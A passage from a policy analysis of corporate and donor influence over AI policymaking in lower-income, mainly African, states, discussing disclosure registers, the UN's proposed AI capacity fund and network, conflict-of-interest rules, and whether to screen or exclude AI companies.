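A public register lists who gave what to whom. For AI policy, it would need to cover experts provided for free, cloud credits, flights and drafting help as well as money. The Pan African Review piece on corporate capture recommends that governments require technology companies to disclose their lobbying, their funding of officials and advisory bodies, and the full terms of their partnerships.

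Publicity can change which funding an organisation accepts. The WHO Foundation declined further money from Nestlé, which sells infant formula, after campaigners objected to an early donation. In 2018 a public outcry ended a partnership between the Global Fund and the brewer Heineken. In both cases, critics knew the company's name and cared enough to complain. A software company's entry in a ministry's register might not get the same attention.

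Disclosure can even backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the volunteers guessed higher. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Guessing the value of coins differs greatly from drafting a law, but the result is a good reason not to assume that declaring a conflict of interest resolves it.

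Companies can evade a register by giving through an intermediary, calling a gift a partnership, or staying under the reporting threshold. A threshold of $100,000, like the one in the WHO Foundation study, would miss nearly all the gifts that matter to a small ministry, since a return flight and a week of a consultant's time cost far less.

The register could be a spreadsheet that one official updates whenever an offer arrives. It should record the date of the offer, the donor's funders, the subject, who asked for the help and which drafts the help affected. Researchers also need a dated record like this to test for agenda capture. Of the four safeguards, the register gives a poor state the most information for the least work, but someone outside the ministry has to read it.

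### The UN's proposed fund for AI

AI has no counterpart to Article 5.3. The UN has got furthest, with a proposal for a pooled fund. An advisory body recommended one in September 2024, and the secretary-general set out a design in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion, mostly for countries with almost no AI capacity, and would pay for computing, data, skills and national strategies. It would also pay to train legislators and regulators, but oversight is not its main purpose.

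Several parts of the design would limit donors' influence. Independent technical panels would assess the investments, countries would ask for what they need, and the fund would publish its contributions and decisions. Smaller donors and civil society would have an advisory group "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". The fund would also have an exit strategy, which the polio programme lacked. But donors would sit on the steering committee, and the design doesn't limit any one donor's share or list types of companies whose money the fund should refuse. It also calls for aggregate financial reports, which would make it hard to trace which country a contribution went to.

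Under the fund's design, large technology platforms could voluntarily contribute 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion of such transactions at the higher rate, or $10 trillion at the lower one. A fixed percentage gives a company little say over how the fund spends the money, much like the airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid. But governments impose the airline charge by law, whereas a platform could stop paying whenever it disliked the fund's decisions.

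The United Nations also suggests that companies could sell their services to these countries at cost or below the usual price, and gain new markets and a supply of skilled workers in return. This is closer to a sales discount than to philanthropy. A matching service would offer cloud credits, courses and similar support to countries that ask for them, in line with their national AI strategies. Following the national strategy is a weaker safeguard where companies helped write it, as they did in Nigeria.

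A separate platform would let funders coordinate and agree on common goals while each kept control of its own money. This could stop several donors from running the same course. But if the common goals left out a ministry's problem, the ministry might have no other funder to ask.

None of this has much funding yet. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for $3 billion, which he described in remarks published by the United Nations as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. In July the fund was still "proposed", according to the *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026) from the South Centre, a think tank that belongs to developing countries.

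A fund of $3 billion looks distant, and politics may keep it that way. In September a White House adviser told the Security Council that talks on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 25 November a UN committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured resources to take a meaningful part in the next UN dialogue on AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). That dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

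### The UN network and African pooling

Saudi Arabia and Kenya initiated the UN's capacity network, which launched in Geneva on 5 July 2026 with nearly 30 centres from 19 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). Institutions from Kenya, Senegal, Ethiopia and the African Union were among the signatories of its cooperation framework. Members, mainly universities and research centres, share expertise, computing power, data and training.

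This network could give a ministry somewhere other than a company to turn for a course or a second opinion, but it doesn't remove outside influence. *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (Zong, 2026) describes how a centre at Fudan University, which has strong support from Shanghai's government, led the core preparatory work and helped draft the operating rules. Germany's foreign office nominated the German member, a research institute on the internet and society whose founding funder was Google. A ministry should know about these ties before it asks for advice, though they don't make the advice bad.

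The network's rules matter because the UN expects it to channel gifts from companies as well as universities. In July, the German institute HIIG (2026) described the network's governance processes as still being developed. This would be a good time to add a rule that every course or dataset must carry its funder's name.

African governments have also tried to pool money themselves. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, they announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. Munga (2026) writes in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* that the fund had "yet to take off" more than a year later. It is mainly for infrastructure, so it might do little for regulators even if fully funded. A far smaller African Union fund for inspectors and legal drafters would probably do more to protect ministries from donors' agendas, and governments could finance it with modest fees.

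Some new bodies are bringing companies closer to policymaking. In July 2026 ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, launched a commission on AI with 40 members from governments, companies and international organisations. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda is a co-chair, and the digital ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo sit alongside telecoms companies such as MTN and Vodafone. Munga sees the commission as a chance to attract private money for African infrastructure, which is plausible. But the commission will also recommend ways to strengthen trust in AI, and the tobacco guidelines would not allow tobacco companies a similar role in tobacco policy.

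### National rules for AI advisers

Rules specifically for people who advise governments on AI are hard to find in lower-income states. General public-service law covers part of the problem. Kenya passed a Conflict of Interest Act in 2025, and Nigeria's constitution contains a code of conduct that limits the gifts officials may accept.

Laws like these aim mainly at personal gain. A company that lends a ministry a free expert doesn't enrich any official, so a civil servant could accept the offer without breaking a rule about gifts. The expert may not count as a public officer, and so might have nothing to declare.

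A ministry could close much of this gap with a one-page form. Anyone who drafts, reviews or advises on AI rules would list their employer, their clients and their organisation's largest funders over the past three years. Such a form would have exposed the SABMiller-backed consultant whom two governments presented as an Australian official. People with a direct interest could still answer questions, but would leave before officials decided on the text. Because the form relies on honest answers, it would need a penalty for false ones, such as removal from the process.

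### Are AI companies more like tobacco companies or drug companies?

The first argument for excluding AI companies is that the laws officials are drafting will bind them, and some have lobbied hard against such laws elsewhere. At the UN dialogue in July, business groups stated that expanding access to AI would require "supportive policy conditions" (AfICTA, *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). It is normal for business groups to want this, but the statement links companies' help to the rules they will face. Exclusion is also the only safeguard that a ministry with three staff can apply properly. Officials could still hold the meetings that regulation requires, which even the tobacco guidelines allow.

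The case for screening company help rather than banning it is that a health ministry has no use for cigarettes, while most AI ministries want hospitals and schools to use AI. Medicines are a closer comparison for AI. They can do serious harm and their makers profit from weak rules, but a government can't improve health by refusing to deal with those makers. Drug regulators talk to manufacturers constantly. A ban would also have ruled out the course that Rwanda made compulsory for its public servants.

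AI products differ in whether they serve the public aim. Software that reads X-rays in a clinic with no radiologist resembles a medicine in this respect. An app that makes fake nude pictures of real people has no public use to weigh against the harm, so its maker has no more claim to a seat than a cigarette company does. One firm may sell both useful and harmful systems, so a list of banned companies would work less well for AI than for tobacco.

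The argument that regulators need companies' knowledge is often overstated. Drug regulators depend on companies for trial results, but they don't need company workshops to get them, because a company can't sell a medicine until it hands over the results. The need for information is a reason to require companies to answer questions on the record, not to let them train the inspectors or write the first draft.

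A small state may lack the power to require anything of a large AI developer. If Malawi demanded test results, the developer could ignore the demand or stop offering its product there. Small medicines regulators face the same problem, and many rely on WHO's assessments of drugs and vaccines instead of repeating the work. No equivalent service exists yet for AI. African governments could jointly ask for test results as a condition of public contracts and share what they learned. Until they do, some ministries will learn only what a seller chooses to tell them about its system, and a strict ban on contact with sellers would leave them knowing even less.

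On this evidence, the better rule is to screen AI companies in general and exclude them from particular tasks. The table shows how the two tests apply to common kinds of help.

| Company help | Does it serve the public aim? | Can the state get it elsewhere? | Reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic AI course for clerks and nurses | Yes | Partly, from UN bodies and universities | Accept and disclose |
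| Facts about how a model works and fails | Yes | Often not | Require in writing and publish where possible |
| Free cloud services | Sometimes | Yes, if there is money to buy them | Accept only with a known later price and a way to leave |
| Training for a regulator's staff | Yes, but the company is a subject of the regulation | Yes, for a small group | Exclude |
| Drafting national policy | It may, but the company has a stake in the text | Yes, from academics and other governments | Exclude from drafting, invite public comments |

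The rule on cloud services matches Wilton Park's advice on exit plans. The rule on drafting is the weakest, since a ministry with no lawyer may find academics and other governments too slow. In that case, publishing a company's draft under the company's name would be better than pretending the ministry wrote it.

Screening funders for a sales motive doesn't work for foundations that sell nothing. The Gates Foundation or a funder worried about catastrophic AI risk would pass, and could still keep a small ministry working on one subject all year. Limiting these foundations' control over how their money is spent matters more than excluding them. A foundation that wants to show it isn't setting the agenda can put its money into a pool with a broad purpose, or let the ministry spend a fixed share of every grant on problems the foundation has never mentioned.
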